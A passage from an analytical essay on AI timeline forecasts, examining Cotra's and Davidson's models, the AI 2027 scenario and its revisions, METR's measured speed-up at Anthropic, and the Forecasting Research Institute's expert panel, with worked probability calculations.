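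Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but values the method for setting rough limits on the date. But an error in the growth rate shifts those limits too. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, observed that Cotra's model used single values for such rates where it should have used ranges, which probably made it overconfident. With a range wide enough to include threefold progress in algorithms, the model would have assigned more than 8% probability to the years before 2030.

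By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave probabilities for events by the end of that year, including 10% for the nearly full automation of AI research and development and 5% for AI that outperforms top human experts. These will be much easier to score than a median of 2052. With ten months of the year left, she wrote in another post on the blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

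### Which of Davidson's inputs can be tested

Davidson's growth rates can be tested the same way as Cotra's. His lower figure for the most expensive training run by 2036 was $100 million, and the leaked figure for GPT-4 was already $63 million by 2023. Using his higher spending figure instead of his lower one raises the probability from the computing rule from 7% to 13%.

Growth data can't test the first-trial probability, which matters more than any other input. Davidson suggests testing the method on other technologies by listing those that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether the results are well calibrated. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that about 25% of such technologies succeed within a century, while 1/1000 implies about 9%. If 25% is right, it would take about 27 independent technologies, on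 average, for the evidence to favor it over 9% by 20 to 1. A historical study of that size is feasible. Its main weakness would be the list, because people today are more likely to remember the predictions that came true. The study would also test the first-trial probability for ambitious technologies in general, and AGI may be harder than most.

### Reference classes, start dates and visible progress

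Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AGI with immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold, and powered flight counted from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Some of these would give a first-trial probability far below 1/300. Across the widest range that Davidson considers defensible, from 1/3000 to 1/50, the calendar-year estimate goes from 0.5% to 12%. He responds by combining several weak comparisons, weighted by how closely they resemble AGI. Alchemy resembles it less than most, since no serious scientific field is now trying to make gold from lead, while most experts think AGI is possible. This narrows the range, but he still accepts that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, which gives estimates from 1.6% to 8.9%. People can easily use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to decide which comparison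 is right.

A reader commenting on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* goes further and calls the framework useless, because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. The wording is awkward, but a forecaster doesn't have to judge a single year directly. She can decide how likely success was within the first fifty or hundred years and work backwards to the probability for the first trial. It then makes almost no difference whether she divides the time into years or months.

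Davidson reduces the effect of the start date by weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress. People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, and counting every year since 5000 BC equally as a failure would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. But technological progress was much slower in the Bronze Age than in the twentieth century. With the weighting, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. The start date matters more if the first-trial probability is higher. At 1/100, with research as the unit, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from about 15% to 25%.

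The framework also assumes that every trial has the same underlying chance of success, which makes AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. But researchers probably had to solve several problems first. Davidson tried a version in which AGI needs two independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. This version doesn't account for how many of the achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows that three independent achievements are still missing, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three is 0.8%. Knowing something about the state of AI can therefore change the estimate far more than the choice of formula does.

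Davidson excludes that knowledge on purpose. He intends his number as a starting point, and says that people who trust more direct evidence should rely on it less. In 2021 he expected the state of AI to lower the near-term probabilities, because systems then were so far from AGI. Most of the evidence since then supports higher ones. Someone who starts from his 4.6% and now believes that AGI is 50% likely by 2036 has raised the odds from about 1:21 to 1:1, so she must think that what AI systems have done is about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Another forecaster can start from the same prior, put that ratio at 5, and end up at 19%. The two can then argue about how strong the evidence is, and about which results in the next year or two would change either number.

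## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: a published forecast revised in public

Davidson deliberately left the abilities of AI systems out of his prior. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts mostly on those abilities. It has revised its forecasts every few months since April 2025, and its posts usually explain what caused each revision. In August 2026 it also published a probability, which was tested against new evidence within three months.

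### The scenario and the model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. Unreliable AI agents appear in mid-2025, and by early 2026 they are speeding up the company's coding. China combines its AI projects in response. AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like.

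The group published a timelines model alongside the story. It forecast when the *superhuman coder* would arrive, an AI that matches a leading AI company with thirty times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working thirty times as fast. One version of the model extended the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluator METR calls the time horizon. The other started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for the gaps between a benchmark and real work. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model was missing things.

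In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal published a long attack on this model. One target was the model's *superexponential* curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If AI can now handle one-hour tasks, the first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take a total of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The time horizon would therefore become infinite after five years, even if AI could now handle only one-second tasks.

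The forecasters' main defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it gives little evidence of when it will start or how sharp it will be. They kept the curve but withdrew another argument for it, which relied on the gap between companies' internal and public models. They also apologised for sharing a graph on social media that didn't match a typical run of the model, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the model. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

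### Why people read the scenario as a median forecast

The group's *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, was 2027 when it published *AI 2027*. A mode can come well before the median if the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years. Her mode is 2027, but she gives only a 30% chance of AGI by the end of that year, and her median is in 2029.

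AI 2027 was written one period at a time, which may have made its story even faster. One reader pointed out that choosing the most likely next step each time makes the whole sequence too fast. For example, suppose four consecutive steps each have a constant hazard rate and take six months on average. The most likely duration for each step is close to zero, but the most likely total is 18 months and the median total is 22. Lifland answered that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year.

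People understandably missed the distinction. *AI 2027* has a single year in its title and calls its story a "best guess" in the introduction. The note explaining that the medians were later than 2027 was added on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had hinted at this earlier. It answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move this fast, because Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028.

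When the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode, 2027, with the new median and reported a dramatic delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists this error in The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Some of them also took the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the default settings were Lifland's. The group admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, but by less than the comparison with 2027 suggested.

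### The AI Futures Model

The new model forecasts how quickly AI will automate research on AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines several milestones along the way, of which three matter most here:

- An *automated coder* can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the company's AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the best human researcher. It makes the human researchers obsolete.
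- A *top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. This is what the group means when it gives a date for AGI.

An automated coder is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder in the 2025 forecast, so the dates for the two are not quite comparable. The first two definitions also depend on choices that a company may never have to make, so it will be hard to say exactly when either milestone has arrived.

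The inputs include the computing available for training and for experiments, the number of human researchers, and estimates of how AI's abilities grow. At the centre is *effective compute*, the computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If S is software efficiency, then

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β,

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, just to keep the growth rate constant. AI raises research effort, which raises S, which in turn produces better AI. Whether this feedback runs away depends largely on β and on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

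Many of these inputs are guesses, so the group runs the model many times, drawing each input from a range, and gets a spread of dates for every milestone. The forecasters then adjust the results for what they think the model has missed. In December 2025, Lifland's adjusted forecast for the automated coder had a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

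With Lifland's inputs set to their medians, the 2025 model had dated the superhuman coder to January 2027, and the new one dated it to December 2031. The group breaks down the five years as follows:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the computing needed for experiments | About 1 year |
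| New estimates of other inputs | About 1 year |

The two years in the first row came partly from a bug and partly from the 2025 model in effect setting β to zero. Only 0.6 years of the five-year revision came from seeing AI's time horizons grow more slowly than the earlier inputs had implied. Most of the revision therefore corrected the forecasters' own reasoning rather than responding to new evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't cover such corrections, since it assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything her beliefs imply.

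METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) criticizes the structure of the AI Futures Model. It counts 33 adjustable inputs in the model and offers an alternative with eight. Its main objection is to the input for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, an assumption that titotal had also attacked. Changing this input could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The critique suggests measuring *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, instead. The AI Futures forecasters doubted that uplift would be much more precise, but agreed that it might become the better basis by the end of 2026.

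They made the change in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the time-horizon method "serviceable" but list its huge weaknesses. They add methods based on coding uplift and on AI companies' revenue. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. In the full model, progress speeds up as AI automates more of the work, so the date is earlier.

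Uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on another METR study, while Anthropic's employees had estimated 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, the simple calculation gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. One reader also questioned whether uplift was the right quantity, since programmers could become far more productive without AI ever being able to work alone. The reply was that AI would probably take over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair guide to how much is left.

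The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had made the estimates.

### The medians at each revision

These are the medians that Kokotajlo (K) and Lifland (L) stated. A dash means that the written posts give no median.

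| Revision | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | L: 2030 (superhuman coder) | – | K: 2028; L: 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | – | – | K: end of 2029; L: 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | K: around 2030; L: 2035 |
| January 2026 | K: late 2029; L: early 2032 | – | K: December 2030; L: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | K: mid-2028; L: mid-2030 | – | K: about mid-2029; L: about mid-2033 |
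| August 2026 | – | K: December 2028 | K: November 2028 |
| November 2026 | – | K and L: in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Over nineteen months, Kokotajlo shifted his median for TED-AI later by nearly three years and then earlier by about three, returning it roughly to where it started. According to the January 2026 post, his median had previously moved much further, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in 2025.

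The reasons for the moves differ. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to data, since new models had continued the fast growth in time horizons. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The medians alone don't show whether a forecast moved because progress was faster or because the requirement was lowered.

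The assumptions behind the forecasts also changed. Until August 2026, some of the forecasters allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, while others assumed that nobody would. The group then decided that all its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If somebody slows AI down substantially, a late arrival won't count against these forecasts, and they will be hard to score at all.

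Kokotajlo's August medians come from a reader's question under AI Futures Project's post. The reader asked how TED-AI could have an earlier median than the superhuman AI researcher. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should normally match them at AI research too, so TED-AI's median shouldn't come first. The inconsistency is only a month, though, and may just reflect separate adjustments to the two curves.

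Another reader noticed that the two men's forecasts weren't converging, even though the men shared a model and most of their evidence. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Their forecasts for TED-AI were three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart a year later. By November 2026, both thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

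### Grading the story against events

The story gives no probabilities, so it can't have a Brier or log score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measure its speed instead. For each quantity they estimate a *pace of progress*, which is 1 if reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. In effect,

pace = months the story took to reach today's real level / months that have actually passed.

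AI 2027 has a leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third of what the scenario predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They averaged within categories first, so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate, and got results between 58% and 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, their range was 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

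They convert the pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by it. In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace this takes 21/0.65 = 32 months, which gives December 2027. At 75% it takes 28 months, which gives August 2027. The calculation assumes that real progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace even as the scenario accelerates, which is a strong assumption to base on an average over valuations, benchmarks and data centres.

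The comparison also depends on which version of the forecast is used. AI's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on the graph that the group originally shared, but at 104% of the pace in a run that represented the model properly. Some of the rise since February may come from a change in the metrics, because the August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. On one of these, a test of fixing software bugs, AI had reached only 74.5%, while the story predicted 85%. The worst prediction in August was about how much the public cares about AI. The forecasters suggested that they might have left it out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is a reasonable argument, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before they knew the result.

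Uplift was far below what AI 2027 predicted, mostly because AI Futures Project's forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers when they wrote the scenario. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year, so uplift appeared to have barely grown, even though they believed it had grown a lot. One critic objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift was at 17% of its predicted level.

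*AI 2027* has done well on revenue. In the story, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point, and he counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate AI forecasts of the period. It did less well on politics, as the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects.

### A speed-up with a stated probability under 4%

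The November revision began with a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, by about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

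In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The simplest way to get 1.7 is to take 80% of the extra 0.9, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 is a much bigger achievement than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing for experiments, which better staff can't replace. The estimate also put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although uplift had still been far behind that scenario in August.

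In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. If we treat this as a yes-or-no forecast of 4% and accept METR's estimate, its Brier score is 0.92 on the 0-to-1 scale. The likelihood ratio favours a 20% forecast over this one by 5 to 1.

But nobody had asked about 1.7 in August, and Lifland and colleagues picked that threshold only after METR reported. As with the survey milestones, a surprise picked out afterwards is weaker evidence. This does little to excuse the forecast, though, because the model's main purpose is to predict the speed of AI-assisted research.

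### Keeping the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues then used the same model to get new dates. They kept its existing ranges for the inputs, discarded the runs that didn't match the observed speed-up, and looked at when the remaining runs reached each milestone:

P(milestone by a date, given the speed-up) = matching runs that reach it by then / all matching runs.

This applies Bayes' rule by counting runs. Each run is a hypothesis about how AI develops, and the number of runs of each kind represents the prior. Runs that contradict the evidence get a likelihood of zero, and all the matching runs get the same likelihood. Among the matching runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months after the post.

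The 1.7 used in the calculation is not an observed fact, since it depends on an uncertain growth rate and a guess about AI's share of it. If AI's share were 50% rather than 80%, the speed-up would be 1.45. METR also removed from the public report its evidence that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

An invented example shows how much this matters when the prior is low. Suppose 300 of 10,000 runs have the speed-up, and 80% of those reach a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, compared with 20% of the other 9,700. If we discard the runs without the speed-up, the probability of a superhuman AI researcher by then rises from 22% to 80%. Now suppose that METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the speed-up was real and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The report is then 12 times as likely if the speed-up is real,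 but it raises the probability that the speed-up is real only from 3% to 27%, and the probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 only to 36%. Someone who fully trusted the August model should have suspected that METR's estimate was too high.

Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model had been wrong. They may well be right, but then it is odd to rely on the runs that still match. Those runs are the model's most extreme, and they may match for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching run, AI was already as good at choosing experiments as a median human researcher by September 2026. If the real speed-up came from something else, such as better coding, these runs will give dates that are too early.

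When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, which also supports this worry. Most of the runs that matched in November had been accelerating faster than AI really had, so matching a single point had favoured the explosive ones. Matching more points helps, but it leaves fewer runs and can't add possibilities the model never contained. The forecasters looked for the model's error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion about it.

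The forecasters also used simpler methods. A straight-line extension of AI's recent progress in research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Other simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods leave out most of the model, but several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own work, so an error in those sources would affect them together. The forecasters' final view, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, is closer to these results than to February.

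The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision went in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people should have made much of this update months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving internally. The disagreement over 2027 is fairly small. If he means 45% and the group means 60%, either outcome will favour one forecast over the other by less than 1.4 to 1.

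## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: the same people asked again

The AI Futures Project's revisions come from a handful of people, while AI Impacts surveys thousands of researchers but draws a new sample each time. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, has asked the same few hundred people five or six questions about AI roughly every month. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions every year to see how each person's answers change.

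### Members, pay and prizes

Over the first three waves, 339 experts took part: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares them with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Institute looked for experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at well-known think tanks. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list barely changed the results.

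Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters $83, though the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44. There are also prizes for accuracy, which AI Impacts' surveys don't have. The Institute scores probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, such as a benchmark result, panelists usually state their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and each percentile gets its own penalty. If x is the stated percentile, α is its level (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and y is the outcome, then

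penalty = α(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − α)(x − y) if y is below x.

Raising x a little lowers the penalty at rate α when the outcome is above x, and increases it at rate 1 − α when the outcome is below. These effects balance when the outcome has a probability of exactly α of falling below x. That is what a percentile means, so the rule is proper. (Averaged over all percentiles and doubled, this penalty is the continuous ranked probability score.)

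The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty before it awards prizes, but its white paper leaves a full description of the method for later. The Institute also admits in the paper that large prizes for top performers could encourage exaggerated forecasts.

### From individual answers to a panel forecast

The published figure is usually the median of the experts' own medians. For the share of US work hours that people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030, it is 18%. To show the uncertainty around such a figure, the Institute fits a curve to each person's percentiles and averages the curves. The variance of the combined curve has two parts:

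total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their means.

Suppose one forecaster expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within forecasters and the variance between them are then both 100, so half of the total comes from disagreement. The panel's real split is almost the same, with 49% within forecasters and 51% between them. On work hours, the middle half of the combined curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, so the 18% is a poor summary on its own. The combined curve is better as a description of the panel's opinions than as a forecast, because an average of well-calibrated curves is not well calibrated.

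The background information that panelists read can also shift their answers. The question on work hours gave the current level as 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put it at about 4.1%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of that year and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Anybody who had read 2% and answered 4% overestimated growth, although the forecast looks like another case of underestimating AI because 4% was below the actual figure. They were predicting that the share would double, while the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only 39%.

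### AGI by majority vote

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
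- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same post words the definition differently. It requires AI to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard. The two-part version is more detailed and is presumably the one that panelists answered.)

Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so nobody has to test a system against these conditions.

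A vote avoids some of the trouble with fixed technical criteria. Metaculus's general question could stay open for years because nobody has had a robot assemble a model Ferrari, whereas panelists can look at what AI systems do. They can also disregard a test that AI passes for the wrong reasons. In the fifth wave, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of the superforecasters thought this would mean little. Their baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. Several new systems also take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. If each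 of fifty systems had an independent 2% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

Fixed criteria can also exclude events that are very close to what the question is about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panel of voters might have counted it, but then forecasters would also have had to guess how generous the voters would be.

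The main weakness of the AGI question is that it asks for a forecast of other people's opinions, including those of people who may not have joined the panel yet. The Institute has committed to three years of surveys, but the question runs for more than seventy. The panel's make-up has already changed. The Institute described it as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists in the first wave, but by November 2025 the shares were 22% and 20%. Different kinds of expert have given similar forecasts so far, so this change may not matter much, but nobody knows who would be voting in 2060.

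Voters may also have a stake in the result, since a panelist who forecast a late date can protect her score by denying that AGI exists. The Institute plans to reward honest answers in similar votes due around 2030, but by November 2025 it hadn't settled on a method. One candidate is reciprocal scoring, which would reward voters for agreeing with each other. Opinion is also likely to lag behind ability. Some people thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI and others didn't, and a majority might agree that a system is AGI only years after it first met both conditions.

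An earlier question, in the first wave, asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the white paper reports this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, objected that the answers may not be probabilities. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. So should one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. The first forecaster is certain that "rapid" will lose the vote, because the most popular of three options must get at least a third of the votes. The AGI question avoids this ambiguity because it asks for the probability of a majority.

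### Why 2050 is not the panel's median

The heading above the AGI result in the Institute's post gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast. It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by that year. But panelists answered in two steps. They first gave the probability that a majority would recognise AGI before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year in which they would expect this *if it happens*, and 2050 is the median answer to that second question. The chance of recognition by 2050 is therefore about

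0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The experts also gave 25% and 75% points for the second question, so the same multiplication works for other dates:

| By | Chance if AGI is recognised before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The third row comes from a straight line between 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median about seven years after the published one. Superforecasters also said 80% and had a conditional median of 2047, so their implied overall chance by 2047 is again 40%.

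These overall figures are only approximate, because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 90% chance of being recognized before 2100. If that happens, they give it a 50%, 30% and 90% chance, respectively, of coming by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are 25%, 24% and 81%, with a median of 25%. With some other answers, the true median would be above 40%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact figure if the experts fall in the same order on both questions, because the same person then gives both median answers. In the real panel, the experts who are surest that AGI will come probably do tend to expect it sooner, but the Institute could get exact figures by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

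In the ninth wave, experts answered a question in the same format about an AI-driven disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens by then, a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Together, these imply about a 31% chance by 2035.

### Nine months of updating

In its first wave, the panel forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels. The Institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered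 both times.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the same people answered both times, the change can't come from new respondents, as it might in AI Impacts' surveys or Metaculus's medians. But people who left the panel might have changed their forecasts differently.

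The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, four months of organised debate had barely changed either group's long-run risk forecasts. This panel had no organised debate, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, presumably in response to the same news.

Individuals moved much more than the averages did. Among all participants, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. It is hard to think of news from those nine months that should have made so many people sharply lower their estimate of AI's importance, though some may have had good reasons. Part of the movement is probably noise, since a person who has forgotten her first answer may give a different one even if her beliefs haven't changed. The Institute could measure this noise by asking some panelists the same question twice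 within a few weeks.

The Institute calls the question "inherently subjective" and doesn't plan to resolve it, so nobody will ever score these updates against an outcome. The test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty doesn't need an outcome, so it could be applied to each panelist's probability for Level 9 or above. But the 264 panelists are reacting to the same news, so their results would amount to far fewer than 264 independent tests.

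### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Several of the panel's other forecasts can already be compared with events. One uses METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the AI takes.

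A system's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. If it has even odds on 12-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is 12 hours. Its odds on 3-hour tasks are then 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is only 3 hours.

These are the median expert's forecasts on four questions:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
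|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps to | 20% chance by the end of 2030 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |

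The panel's clearest miss was on FrontierMath. The best AI score was 19% when the Institute wrote the question, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030. AI passed 90% more than four years before that date. The public did worse, with a median forecast of 50%.

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* attributes the 33% score to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. But forecasters could have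 allowed for this, and the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

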